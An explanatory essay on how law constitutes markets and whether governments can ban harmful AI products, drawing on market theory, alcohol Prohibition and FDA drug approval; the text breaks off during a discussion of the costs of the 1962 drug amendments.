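# How governments make markets, and whether they can keep harmful AI products off them

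## How law makes a market possible

Market regulation is the set of rules by which governments decide what people may sell, to whom and on what terms. Governments use these rules to keep some products off the market entirely, and some advocates of AI regulation want them to do the same with harmful AI products. These could include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which legislators define by training compute, revenue or tested capability. Since the 1920s, some lawyers, sociologists and political scientists have argued that markets depend on rules about property, contract and liability that governments write and enforce, and that no "free market" existed before those rules. They therefore dispute the premise of a common reply to calls for regulation, that the state should stay out and leave the matter to the market, because they think the state is already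 involved.

Even a simple purchase depends on many kinds of law. Suppose someone pays twenty dollars for a month of access to an AI chatbot. The firm can charge because outsiders may not copy its software or use its servers without permission. Copyright covers the code, while trade-secret and computer-intrusion laws help the firm keep the model's weights (the trained parameters on which the chatbot runs) to itself. The terms of service are a contract. The seller is a limited company, so it can own things and sue in its own name, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. The twenty dollars move through banks and a card network under payment rules that determine who bears the loss if a thief used the card. Consumer law forbids the firm to lie about what the chatbot can do and, in many countries, sets terms for renewal and cancellation. Courts settle disputes, and officials can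 seize assets to enforce their judgments.

The deal would change if any of these laws were missing. Without legal protection for the software, an employee could take the weights and sell the same chatbot at half the price. If there were no limited liability, a small investor might lose her house to pay the firm's debts, and the firm would find it much harder to raise money for its computers.

Scholars call the general argument "constitutive", because it treats law as part of what a market consists of. It has four steps:

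1. Exchange needs entitlements that other people will respect. A buyer pays only for what she could not simply take, and only if she expects to keep it.
2. In a modern economy the state defines those entitlements and enforces them.
3. The state could define them otherwise.
4. So a government that "leaves it to the market" leaves it to the property, contract and liability rules now in force, which are government rules too. The choice is between one set of rules and another.

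Much depends on step 3, because the rules are a political choice only if more than one set of rules could support a market. Dorfman, Dagan and colleagues argue in *The Law of The Markets* that markets are "plural and open to variable design". Lang (2017) supports this view with small examples in *Market Anti-Naturalisms*. The price a person will pay for food depends on whether she may grow her own on common land, and the wage an employer will pay depends on whether the workers may bargain collectively. In each example, a market exists whichever rule applies. Step 2 is more open to dispute, since traders sometimes make and enforce rules among themselves without the state, a practice known as private ordering.

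### Six versions of the argument

Robert Hale of Columbia University gave the argument its classic legal form in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), which criticised a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted a government that prevented destruction and deception, enforced contracts, standardised measures and, with few exceptions, otherwise left industry to run itself. Such a government would appear to coerce people very little. Hale argued that officials who protect a property right do far more than keep the peace, because they force everyone except the owner to leave the property alone, even people who would use it peacefully.

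A man who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is therefore buying the owner's permission, which lifts his legal duty not to touch that bag. A chatbot subscriber likewise pays the firm to lift her duty not to use its machines. Hale also considered a worker without money, who may not eat any food, farm any land or run any machine, because all of it belongs to someone. Property law thus leaves him to choose between an employer's terms and hunger. Customers and workers press back on the owner by withholding their cash or labour, and in Hale's account incomes result from this mutual pressure.

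Hale wanted "coercion" to carry no moral judgment, so that people would argue about which pressures are justified. He also wrote that the law neither creates nor destroys the workers' power to withhold their labour. He conceded much to Carver. He accepted that a person can consistently think that the market's choices are far from ideal and that the government's would be worse, and that officials who have to decide whether a country needs more soap and fewer books "act pretty much in the dark". Hale's argument therefore removes the presumption that existing market outcomes are natural, but it does not show that an official would choose better ones.

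Karl Polanyi argued from history that the state enforced free markets and that administrators had to keep constant watch to hold them open. "There was nothing natural about laissez-faire", he wrote, in a passage that Hodgson, a critic, quotes in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) also argued, as Hale had not, that a fully self-adjusting market was a "stark Utopia" that would have destroyed people and their natural surroundings. He said society therefore took measures to protect itself, which in turn impaired the market and disorganised industry. He called this the "double movement", in which a rival principle of social protection countered the trading classes' push for free trade.

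Here he disagrees with the political scientist Steven Vogel, who thinks protective rules and working markets go together. Vogel uses the term "marketcraft", which he defined on OUPblog as everything governments do to make markets function, such as corporate law, antitrust policy, intellectual property and financial regulation. He considers it a core job of government, on a par with statecraft. His best evidence comes from what politicians call deregulation. As he recounted in ProMarket during the Covid-19 pandemic, American and British officials wanted competition in telephony in the 1980s, but repealing rules could not create it because the incumbents owned the wires. The officials therefore forced incumbents to lease lines to their rivals on favourable terms. With airlines, the United States came closer to simply repealing the rules. Fifty-eight new carriers entered between 1978 and 1990,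 but only one of them was still operating in 2005, and by 2014 four carriers dominated the sector.

Vogel also cites Vlad Tarko of the University of Arizona, who found that economic liberalisation and the number, budgets and staff of regulatory agencies rose together across industrialised countries. The same correlation would appear if freer markets simply gave regulators more to do. Vogel makes a more telling point in ProMarket, where he asks his opponents whether a legislature that loosens the rules on fair use of copyrighted material moves towards the free market or away from it. The answer is not obvious, and AI firms that train models on other people's books have a large stake in the rule. Vogel does not claim that more regulation is always better, and he accepts that industries sometimes capture their regulators. He adds that firms can also profit by lobbying to have rules removed.

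The sociologist Neil Fligstein is the most interested in which firms win. Fligstein (1996), in *Markets as Politics*, listed four kinds of institution that a market needs. Property rights, in his usage, settle who has a claim on a firm's profits. Governance structures are the rules on competition and cooperation, above all antitrust law. Rules of exchange cover billing, shipping, insurance, banking and the enforcement of contracts. Conceptions of control, which are harder to see, are the understandings that firms in a market share about how to compete without ruining each other, and the state must at least not oppose them. Price competition threatens firms' survival, and one of their tactics against it is to involve the state. Laws on these matters are therefore "never neutral", and favour certain groups of firms. Much later, in *The Sociology of Markets*, Fligstein gave the financial crisis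 of 2007–2009 as an example. It ended with the incumbents still in place and five large banks in control of almost 60 per cent of American bank assets. On this view, a safety rule for AI would also be a way for some AI companies to gain an advantage over others.

Hale, Polanyi and Vogel see the state as the main maker of markets, while the legal scholar Katharina Pistor gives a larger part to private lawyers. In *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of *The Code of Capital*, Pistor argues that capital consists of an asset and a legal code. Lawyers take an asset, such as a field, a promise of payment or an idea for a drug, and apply a small set of legal devices to it: contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law. This gives the asset priority over rival claims, durability over time, universality (the claim holds against people everywhere) and, for financial claims, convertibility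 into state money. Corporate law, for example, shields a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors, as ProMarket's *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality* explains. More than the other three do, Pistor distinguishes between assets that are useful without legal coding, such as land that grows food, and assets that exist only in law, such as intellectual property.

Her account also complicates step 4 of the argument. Firms can choose the law under which they incorporate and contract, and they keep its protection abroad as long as one state is willing to back it. Much of the world's capital runs on English or New York law. If a government rewrites its company law, firms may incorporate elsewhere, but the government still controls the conditions of sale to its residents.

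Gregory Brazeal, the most recent of the six, introduces the idea to newcomers in *Guest Column*, a summary of his article for the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*. He starts from a premise he thinks nobody disputes, that markets rest on legal rules, and shows how badly it fits the way Americans talk. If government makes the rules, then "government or the market?" is an illusory choice, especially since corporations, among the biggest actors in any market, exist only through state laws. People on the left make the same mistake as people on the right when they call for "government intervention in the market". Brazeal would drop the phrase and have citizens ask which rules they want, including rules for arrangements that are not markets. He is mainly concerned with inequality, which he thinks people too easily excuse as the natural result of effort. Product safety is a side issue for him,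 as it is for Hale and Pistor, so anyone who uses their work to defend a ban on an AI product is extending it to a new question.

### Three claims of different strength

These authors sound alike, but some make a modest claim and others a radical one. The modest claim is that law helps markets. Economists usually explain this in terms of transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, checking the goods and enforcing the deal. Suppose a month of chatbot access is worth $30 to a customer and costs the firm $10 to supply, leaving a gain of $20 to share. If making sure the firm is honest would take $25 worth of trouble for the customer, no sale takes place. If consumer law reduces that trouble to $2, the sale goes through and $18 of the gain remains. Lang calls this a "facilitative" model, in which the potential deal already exists and law removes the obstacles to it.

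A stronger claim is that modern markets cannot exist without law. Fligstein makes this claim when he writes that capitalist firms could not operate without collective rules, and many defenders of free markets accept a version of it. Vogel notes that Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman accepted that markets need the rule of law and the protection of property. They wanted little beyond that. The claim is hard to deny for software subscriptions, because statute creates both the seller and much of what it sells.

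The most radical claim is that no market arrangement exists prior to law. In the earlier example, the customer's $30 depends on whether she could lawfully get a free copy of the same model elsewhere. The firm's $10 depends on whether it must pay the writers whose text it trained on and compensate people whom the chatbot harms. Both numbers change if those rules change, so there was no deal independent of law that the law then made possible. Lang calls such theories "truly constitutive" and finds them in Hale's work. He identifies two awkward consequences of these theories. Market prices are no longer a neutral measure of what things are worth to people, and nobody can rank whole legal systems by efficiency, because any measure of efficiency already presupposes one of them.

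Lang adds that an analyst can still ask whether changing one law is efficient while holding the rest of the legal system fixed. Weighing the costs and benefits of banning a single product is this kind of analysis, so it remains possible even on the most radical view.

The claim that modern markets cannot exist without law is enough to answer anyone who says that AI regulation intrudes on a realm where the state was absent. It is also much easier to defend than the radical claim, which has respectable opponents. Brooks (2020), for example, holds that law creates only the black market and merely facilitates other markets. Other critics accept that law is everywhere in markets but deny that this has any bearing on whether a state may, or can, ban a given product.

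### The tools

Levi-Faur, in *Regulatory capitalism*, borrows a distinction between two kinds of rules from the philosopher John Searle. The rules of chess make the game possible, whereas table manners regulate eating, which people would do anyway. A *constitutive rule* of a market is one without which the market, or that kind of market, would not exist in its present form. Copyright in software is an example. A *restrictive rule* forbids or limits a trade that people would otherwise make, such as the sale of cigarettes to children. Some rules are both constitutive and restrictive. Levi-Faur's example is the limit on how long a patent lasts, which ends one monopoly over a medicine but leaves the trademark and the trade in the pills in place.

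States have at least ten tools for shaping what reaches buyers. The mildest is *disclosure*. For example, biscuit makers must list their ingredients, so a shopper with a nut allergy can decide for herself whether to buy. Disclosure works when buyers can understand the information and are the ones at risk, but it does little to protect bystanders.

*Standards* specify how a product must be built or perform. An electric plug, for example, must fit the socket and must not shock the person who pulls it out. Private committees of engineers draft many standards, and legislators then give them legal force by referring to them in law. No one can write a standard for safe plugs without knowing what makes a plug safe, so standards are hard to write for a new technology.

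Under *premarket approval*, a seller may not sell a product, such as a new medicine, until a public body has reviewed the evidence on it and is satisfied. This shifts the burden to the seller, since under most other rules an official who suspects a danger has to act to stop the sale. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that approval also gives buyers confidence in what they take, which would make it partly constitutive. A *licence*, by contrast, usually attaches to the seller. A bar needs one to serve alcohol, and the authority can take it away if the owner serves minors, without finding anything wrong with the alcohol itself.

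*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct has caused. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, she can sue the bottler. No official has to foresee the accident, and the bottler has a reason to test its glass because it may have to pay. But the money comes after the injury, the customer has to show what caused it, and a bankrupt firm may be unable to pay her. Liability also can't fully compensate for harm that exceeds the firm's assets.

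Two tools deal with products already in circulation. *Withdrawal* stops further supply. If a factory finds glass in its baby food, for example, shops clear the jars from their shelves. *Recall* takes back what users already have, so parents return the jars in their kitchens. Recall is much harder, because the firm has to reach people whose names it may not know.

A *ban* forbids the sale of a product outright, as many countries have done with lead house paint. It needs inspectors and a definition of the product that sellers cannot easily evade. *Export control* requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, but does not restrict domestic trade. A shop may sell night-vision goggles to a local hunter and still need a licence to post a pair abroad. With *purchasing*, the state acts as a customer. If a city buys only low-emission buses, other buses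 remain legal, but a manufacturer that depends on city contracts will probably build low-emission ones. The effect depends on how large a customer the state is.

The rules that make a market possible also give officials other ways to restrain a seller. A court can refuse to enforce a contract for an unlawful service, and a regulator can forbid banks to process the payments. These measures hurt a firm that wants to trade openly and take money from strangers, but they have much less effect on someone who gives a product away.

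In a federal country, it also matters which level of government makes the rules. The United States Congress can displace state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. It can set a minimum standard and let states keep stricter laws, known as "floor" preemption, or it can use a broader form that displaces the state laws entirely.

Most product law also applies only once a particular event has occurred, commonly *placing on the market*, which is the first supply of a product to others in a territory. A chatbot subscription fits this pattern well. The model stays on the firm's servers, so the firm can withdraw it from every user in an afternoon and has almost nothing to recall. *Internal use* and *open-weight models* fit the pattern badly. In internal use, a developer runs a model it has not released, perhaps to write its own software, and supplies nothing to anyone. The developer of an open-weight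 model has published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can take down its own download page, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

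## Does it follow that the state can ban a product?

American copyright law makes the trade in books possible, but the Constitution forbids Congress to ban most books. So showing that a government created a market is not enough to show that it can ban a particular product from it. Critics of the constitutive argument are a good guide to what else must be proved.

### General rules and single commands

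As Vogel notes, the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that markets need law. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek described the market as a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises when many people follow common rules while pursuing their own plans. Nobody designs the pattern, but Hayek thought it conceivable that legislators could write all the rules and the order would still be spontaneous. He compared government to a factory's maintenance squad, which keeps the machines working and leaves others to decide what to make.

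Hayek did dispute the history, arguing that enforced rules of conduct are as old as society, while the idea that someone could make law at will came late. But his case against intervention depends on the difference between a rule and a command. For Hayek, a rule applies to an unknown number of people and cases, and people use it for their own ends. A command tells particular people to do a particular thing for an end the commander has chosen. His *Kinds of Order in Society* compares a market order to a crystal: people can create the conditions in which one forms, but they cannot build it by placing each molecule. He concluded that isolated commands "can never improve but must disrupt" a market order, because every action in it adjusts to many others and draws on knowledge that officials lack.

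Suppose an official orders a chemical plant to stop making a solvent after several poisonings. She does not know that a workshop two hundred miles away cleans surgical tools with the solvent, that the substitute costs four times as much, or that the workshop's owner will now put off buying a new steriliser. Hayek argued that no single office could collect all such facts, however able its staff.

By Hayek's own test, though, many product bans are rules. A statute that bans the sale of lead house paint names no seller, applies indefinitely and leaves painters free to choose any other paint. An order to one company to withdraw one product looks much more like a command. Hayek was fairly permissive about general rules in *The Road to Serfdom*. In a passage that PBS reproduces, he wrote that competition rules out some kinds of coercive interference but allows others, and even requires some government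 action. He was willing to let governments prohibit poisonous substances as long as the advantages exceeded the social costs.

Prices also omit some relevant knowledge. Campbell's *The ‘Market’ in the Theory of Regulation* discusses the economist Arthur Pigou's example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. The owner has no market relationship with them over the smoke, so their losses don't appear in his accounts. Campbell regards Hayek's critique of central planning as irrefutable, yet he accepts that governments sometimes have reason to intervene. He sees a prima facie case against intervention because it rests on coercion and officials find it hard to identify the public interest, but good evidence can overcome that presumption.

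Even general rules can go wrong in the way Hayek feared if officials keep changing them. Yarrow (2015), in *The political economy of markets*, calls this "capricious meddling". Officials set a rule to obtain a certain outcome, conditions change, and they rewrite the rule to obtain that outcome again. Traders can no longer predict the rule, so it stops working as one. This is a serious risk for a legislator who wants to restrict a technology that changes every few months.

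### Trade without state courts

Other critics doubt that markets need the state at all. The economic historian Avner Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily keep the proceeds. Greif argued that the merchants told one another which agents had cheated, and that all of them then refused to hire those agents.

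Suppose an agent earns 10 dinars a year in commission and has a chance to steal 40. If only his victim drops him, he can work for another merchant and keep the 40. But if every merchant boycotts him, after four years he has lost as much in commission as he stole, and his losses keep growing, so a young agent does better by staying honest. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later disputed Greif's reading and argued that the traders also used courts.

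Robert Ellickson (1991), in *Order without Law*, found something similar among ranchers in Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed and damaged a neighbour's land, people settled the matter by local norms, often without knowing the law. Peter Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied a harder case, in which one side could rob the other. Producers in precolonial west central Africa kept little in stock for armed middlemen to steal and took payment for goods they had yet to gather. Because the producers then owed them goods, the middlemen had a reason to leave them alive and working.

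The usual reply is that these arrangements are hard to scale. The Maghribi traders belonged to one community, the ranchers expected to be neighbours for decades, and the middlemen had to come back for their goods. A chatbot firm with millions of subscribers has no such ties to most of them. Online reviews partly serve the same purpose as merchants' letters, but the firms that host them themselves depend on company law and contracts. Yarrow takes the sensible middle position that a market's rules include customs and habits as well as laws, and that traders and lawmakers shape them together.

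Private ordering also tends to protect only the people inside the group. The Maghribi boycott punished agents who cheated merchants, but it didn't help strangers whom the merchants' goods might have injured. Private ordering is therefore a poor substitute for product law when a product harms bystanders, yet it poses a serious problem for bans. People who can trade without courts can also trade in banned products, so the sellers who depend least on market law will be the hardest to stop.

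### Regulators who serve the industry

A third group of critics accepts that the state makes markets but asks whose interests it serves in doing so. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries typically seek out regulation and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this capture. The idea belongs to public choice, a school that assumes politicians and officials pursue their own interests as other people do.

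This happens because each firm has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule lets five firms charge 50 million customers an extra dollar a year. Each firm gains $10 million and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while no customer will give up an afternoon to save a dollar. Stigler pointed out that the board controlling entry into American aviation had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The rush of new carriers after 1978 suggests that firms had been waiting to enter. Hayek had similarly complained in the 1940s that every restriction on entry into a trade makes the people outside it less secure.

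AI regulation is clearly vulnerable to capture by large firms. *Rules for Robots*, a paper that the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote while the EU's AI law was still a draft, records that Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI were calling for regulation. A firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on a $20 million licence, which a start-up with $10 million could not afford. The large firm would gain from the licensing rule even if its concern about safety were sincere.

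But other kinds of law can be captured too. Fligstein made much the same complaint about property and competition law, so leaving the law as it stands also benefits some groups. Stigler's theory gives a good reason to ask who drafted a proposed ban and who gains from it, and to count any lost competition as a drawback, but it cannot settle whether the product is dangerous.

### What a ban needs

The constitutive argument removes one objection, that a ban intrudes on a natural order in which the state had no part. A defender of a ban still needs four further premises, and each can fail while the others hold. They can be put as questions:

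1. *Legal authority.* Which law gives officials the power to stop this product, and does it reach the people who supply it?
2. *Practical capacity.* Can officials find the supply and stop it, including supply from people who ignore the law?
3. *A definable product.* Can a legislator describe the product so that sellers cannot escape with a small change and harmless products stay legal?
4. *Benefits above costs.* Does the ban prevent more harm than it causes, counting lost uses, enforcement, illegal trade and weaker competition?

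The American government lacks the authority to ban most books, however dangerous officials think they are. Record companies had copyright law on their side in the early 2000s but lacked the capacity to stop millions of people from sharing songs. Synthetic drugs are hard to define in law because a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell a substance that the statute does not list. The fourth premise can fail even when officials enforce a rule well, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued of American drug approval.

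Knowing that law creates markets may suggest that enforcement could begin with the banks, contracts and investors that a seller needs, but it does not answer any of these questions.

### Alcohol prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. The ban had very strong legal authority because it was in the Constitution. The product was also easy to define, and Congress drew the line at 0.5 per cent alcohol, with exceptions such as communion wine and whiskey on prescription. The ban therefore tests the other two premises.

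Because nobody kept records of illegal sales, Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They estimated that consumption was about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose sharply over several years to about 60–70 per cent. By then the illegal trade had replaced roughly half of the drinking that the ban had first removed.

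It is less clear how much of the remaining gap the law caused. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition, and that it took about another decade to return to its old level. This suggests that the ban had almost no effect in its last years, but the comparison doesn't account for the Depression or the time that breweries and drinking habits needed to recover. Comparing those last years with the years before 1920 suggests that the ban cut drinking by about a third, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed over the 1920s.

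Miron himself became more sceptical. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded, after allowing for other influences, that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. Miron suggested that drinkers may have cared little about price, or that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. The ban may also have failed to raise prices much, because illegal suppliers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply, and he found some support in the data for this explanation. Dills and Miron estimated that constitutional prohibition reduced liver cirrhosis by about 10–20 per cent. Together, these estimates suggest that the ban shrank the trade, though probably by much less than it seemed to in its first years, and never came close to ending it.

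This illegal market is a problem for both sides of the argument. Bootleggers ran a national trade even though they could not sue a customer who failed to pay, so the claim that markets cannot exist without the state's support is too strong for a product as simple as gin. But the market was much worse for buyers, who could not check the label or sue the distiller, and whose bottles might contain wood alcohol. In the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, the economist Mark Thornton grants that consumption seems to have fallen, but he points out that it had been falling before the ban and that annual spending on alcohol rose. He also cites an "Iron Law of Prohibition", according to which stricter enforcement leads to stronger products. A smuggler who can hide only a few crates will fill them with spirits, because a crate of spirits holds far more alcohol than a crate of beer.

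The effects on health were also mixed. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) compared American cities as they legalised alcohol at different times, and linked repeal to an 11.6 per cent fall in the death rate from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisonings. But *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), by the same economists, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 per cent in neighbouring counties that stayed dry. The economists judge that repeal probably harmed public health at the time, which conflicts with the popular view of Prohibition as a pure failure. The rise in dry counties also shows that a local ban can do little when a neighbouring county sells the product.

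The ban affected more than health. Jacks and colleagues reported in a first version of the urban study that homicides fell by 14.7 per cent after repeal, though the current abstract omits the result. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission on alcoholism that recorded less problem drinking in the early years, but also a widespread feeling that the law was an intolerable limit on personal freedom. That resentment was a drawback of the ban in itself, and it presumably weakened enforcement too, because officials depend on citizens to report illegal sales and on juries to convict. The Eighteenth Amendment, which imposed the ban, is the only constitutional amendment that Americans have repealed.

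Alcohol was unusually hard to suppress because anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket could make it, and millions of people wanted it. Officials would have far fewer places to search for a product that needs a billion-dollar factory.

### The argument applied to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt work on AI systems smarter than humans, rely on this difference. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments already regulate a huge number of things and have banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. They say one more ban would barely change the power of the state, though it would matter a great deal to the AI industry. They also argue that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that their proposed ban would bind governments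 as well as companies.

This reply answers the fear that any such ban leads to tyranny, but it is an incomplete case for the ban itself. Every earlier ban had its own statute, inspectors and definition of what was banned, and none of these transfers to AI. Chemical weapons are also an imperfect precedent because ordinary consumers never wanted to buy them.

Besides citing precedents, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that states have the capacity to enforce a ban. They say that building a cutting-edge AI today takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity, which officials could monitor. They concede that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so their case for enforcement depends on acting early. On costs and benefits, they say the bar for state intervention should not be low and that superintelligence easily clears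 it. Their definition of what to ban is the weakest part of their case, because "AI research on the path to smarter-than-human AI" could cover a great deal of ordinary computer science, and an inspector would need something more exact.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and the market failure is substantial. It asks lawmakers to prove that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, and list and rank the alternatives, a procedure it takes from decades of American government guidance. It would not count a few striking examples as proof, and it wants lawmakers to check whether an existing regulation caused the problem. The constitutive argument does not answer this reply, because the institute is asking for evidence about a particular rule and does not rely on the idea of a natural market.

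The institute's confidence in private incentives is easier to question. It praised OpenAI for promising a fifth of its computing power to a safety project called Superalignment, but OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. A firm benefits from a reputation for safety, but it also has reason to use that computing power for other work.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as proof. The institute wants evidence that a problem is substantial and usually systemic. That is reasonable for biased hiring software, because officials can observe the harm and correct the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a disaster that nobody would survive to study, so they think the evidence has to come from argument and early warnings. The institute accepts that existential risks may need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions", but it wants someone to show first that the danger is large enough.

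## Medicines: approval before sale

American drug law, the classic example of premarket approval, requires evidence that a new medicine is safe and that it works. Congress built this system in three steps, two of them after disasters.

### From labels to proof

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. Makers had to disclose ingredients such as alcohol and opium, and they could not lie about what a bottle contained, but they could sell a new drug without testing it.

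*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, describes a mass poisoning caused by a medicine in 1937. That summer Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company checked only its flavour, appearance and smell before sending out 633 crates. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and a laboratory of the American Medical Association found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles, but more than 100 people died.

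The FDA had enough staff to find the medicine but almost no legal ground for seizing it. The label was false because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The sale would have been lawful if the company had called the same liquid a "solution".

In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the firm could start selling. Firms still did not have to show that a drug worked.

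The third step began with a dispute about prices in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) recounts testimony from a drug company's former medical director that clever promotion could make even "a bag of asafetida", a foul-smelling resin, look like a wonder drug. Kefauver's bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe when pregnant women took it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the American market. But its distributor had already given it to American doctors for experimental use, which officials barely supervised, and *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States.

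So the existing veto had worked, and the weak point was the testing. The amendments that Congress passed in 1962 gave the FDA control over human trials. As Kefauver had wanted, they also required firms to prove that a drug was effective for the uses they claimed. They removed the deadline too, so a firm could no longer sell a drug just because officials had failed to object in time.

### How a drug gets approved today

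Suppose a firm has a promising new pill for high blood pressure. It goes through roughly these stages:

1. The firm tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop them.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the pill so that researchers can look for side effects and find a tolerable dose.
3. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
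4. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the new pill or a comparison treatment, and chance decides who gets which. Before the trial starts, the firm names an *endpoint*, the measurement that will decide whether the drug has worked. Here it might be the average fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks.
5. The firm submits all its results. A team of FDA experts has six to ten months to check them and decide.
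6. If the FDA approves the pill, the firm must keep reporting side effects, and the agency can change the label or withdraw its approval.

*Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* puts development at eight to twelve years, and many candidates fail along the way.

This procedure exposes more people to the drug only as the evidence for it improves. It also largely solves the problem that makes synthetic street drugs so hard to ban, which is defining the illegal compounds. Every new drug is illegal to market until the FDA approves it, so Congress did not have to list the dangerous ones. A chemist who alters a molecule slightly has a new drug and must start the procedure again.

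### Why a veto might help a market

A patient can rarely tell whether a medicine works, because she might have recovered without it, as most people with sore throats do. Her doctor knows more but may see only twenty people a year with a given illness, too few to distinguish a drug's effect from chance. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one), but the same reasoning applies to medicines.

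Suppose the quality of a drug, *q*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a unit at *q* and buyers value it at 1.5*q*, so every sale could benefit both sides. If buyers could see *q*, every unit would sell, and the average gain per sale would be 0.5.

But buyers cannot see *q*, so there is one price, *p*, for all units. At any price up to 2, sellers offer only the units worth less than *p* to them. The average unit on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to buyers, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, the average unit is worth only 0.75 to them. If the price drops to 0.75, the sellers of the better units leave, and the average unit is worth only about 0.56. At prices above 2, every unit is on offer but the average one is worth only 1.5 to buyers, so nothing sells at any price.

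Now suppose a regulator bars every unit with quality below 1. At a price of 2, all the remaining sellers are willing to sell. Their units have an average quality of 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to buyers, so they all sell. Banning the worse half of the goods has created a market in the rest, which yields three-quarters of the gains that would be possible if buyers could see quality.

The result depends on how strict the regulator is:

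| Lowest quality admitted | What sells | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.5 | Quality 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.67 | Everything admitted | 89% |
| 1 | Everything admitted | 75% |
| 1.8 | Everything admitted | 19% |

If the approval standard is too low, buyers stay suspicious and the best drugs go unsold. If it is too high, the regulator keeps out drugs that patients would have wanted.

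All this assumes that the regulator can measure quality at little cost, that buyers cannot measure it themselves, and that they trust the regulator's result. If buyers can learn quality for themselves, they have less need of a regulator. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and professional licences can also reassure them.

In *Confidence Games* (2009), Daniel Carpenter argues that approval creates the market for effective drugs, because doctors and patients will use an unfamiliar drug if they trust the process that admitted it. The regulator's power to refuse approval also gives firms a reason to run expensive trials they might otherwise skip, and it discourages firms with poor drugs from applying. In *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), Katz similarly argues that certification makes new drugs more valuable and may encourage innovation, a benefit most cost-benefit studies of drug regulation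 leave out.

This would be too strong as a claim about all medicines. Before 1906, Americans bought huge quantities of patent medicines that nobody had certified. The buyers in Akerlof's model know how bad the average product is and refuse to pay, but many buyers of patent medicines believed the advertisements and risked wasting their money on useless drugs or being poisoned. Carpenter's argument is more convincing for drugs whose benefits show up only in a large trial, because a firm that has run such a trial needs some way to persuade doctors that its results are honest.

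### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman thought the law had done patients more harm than good. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Since the fall might have had other causes, he modelled how many new drugs firms would have introduced without the amendments, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, and it predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962. He therefore blamed the amendments for the whole fall. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

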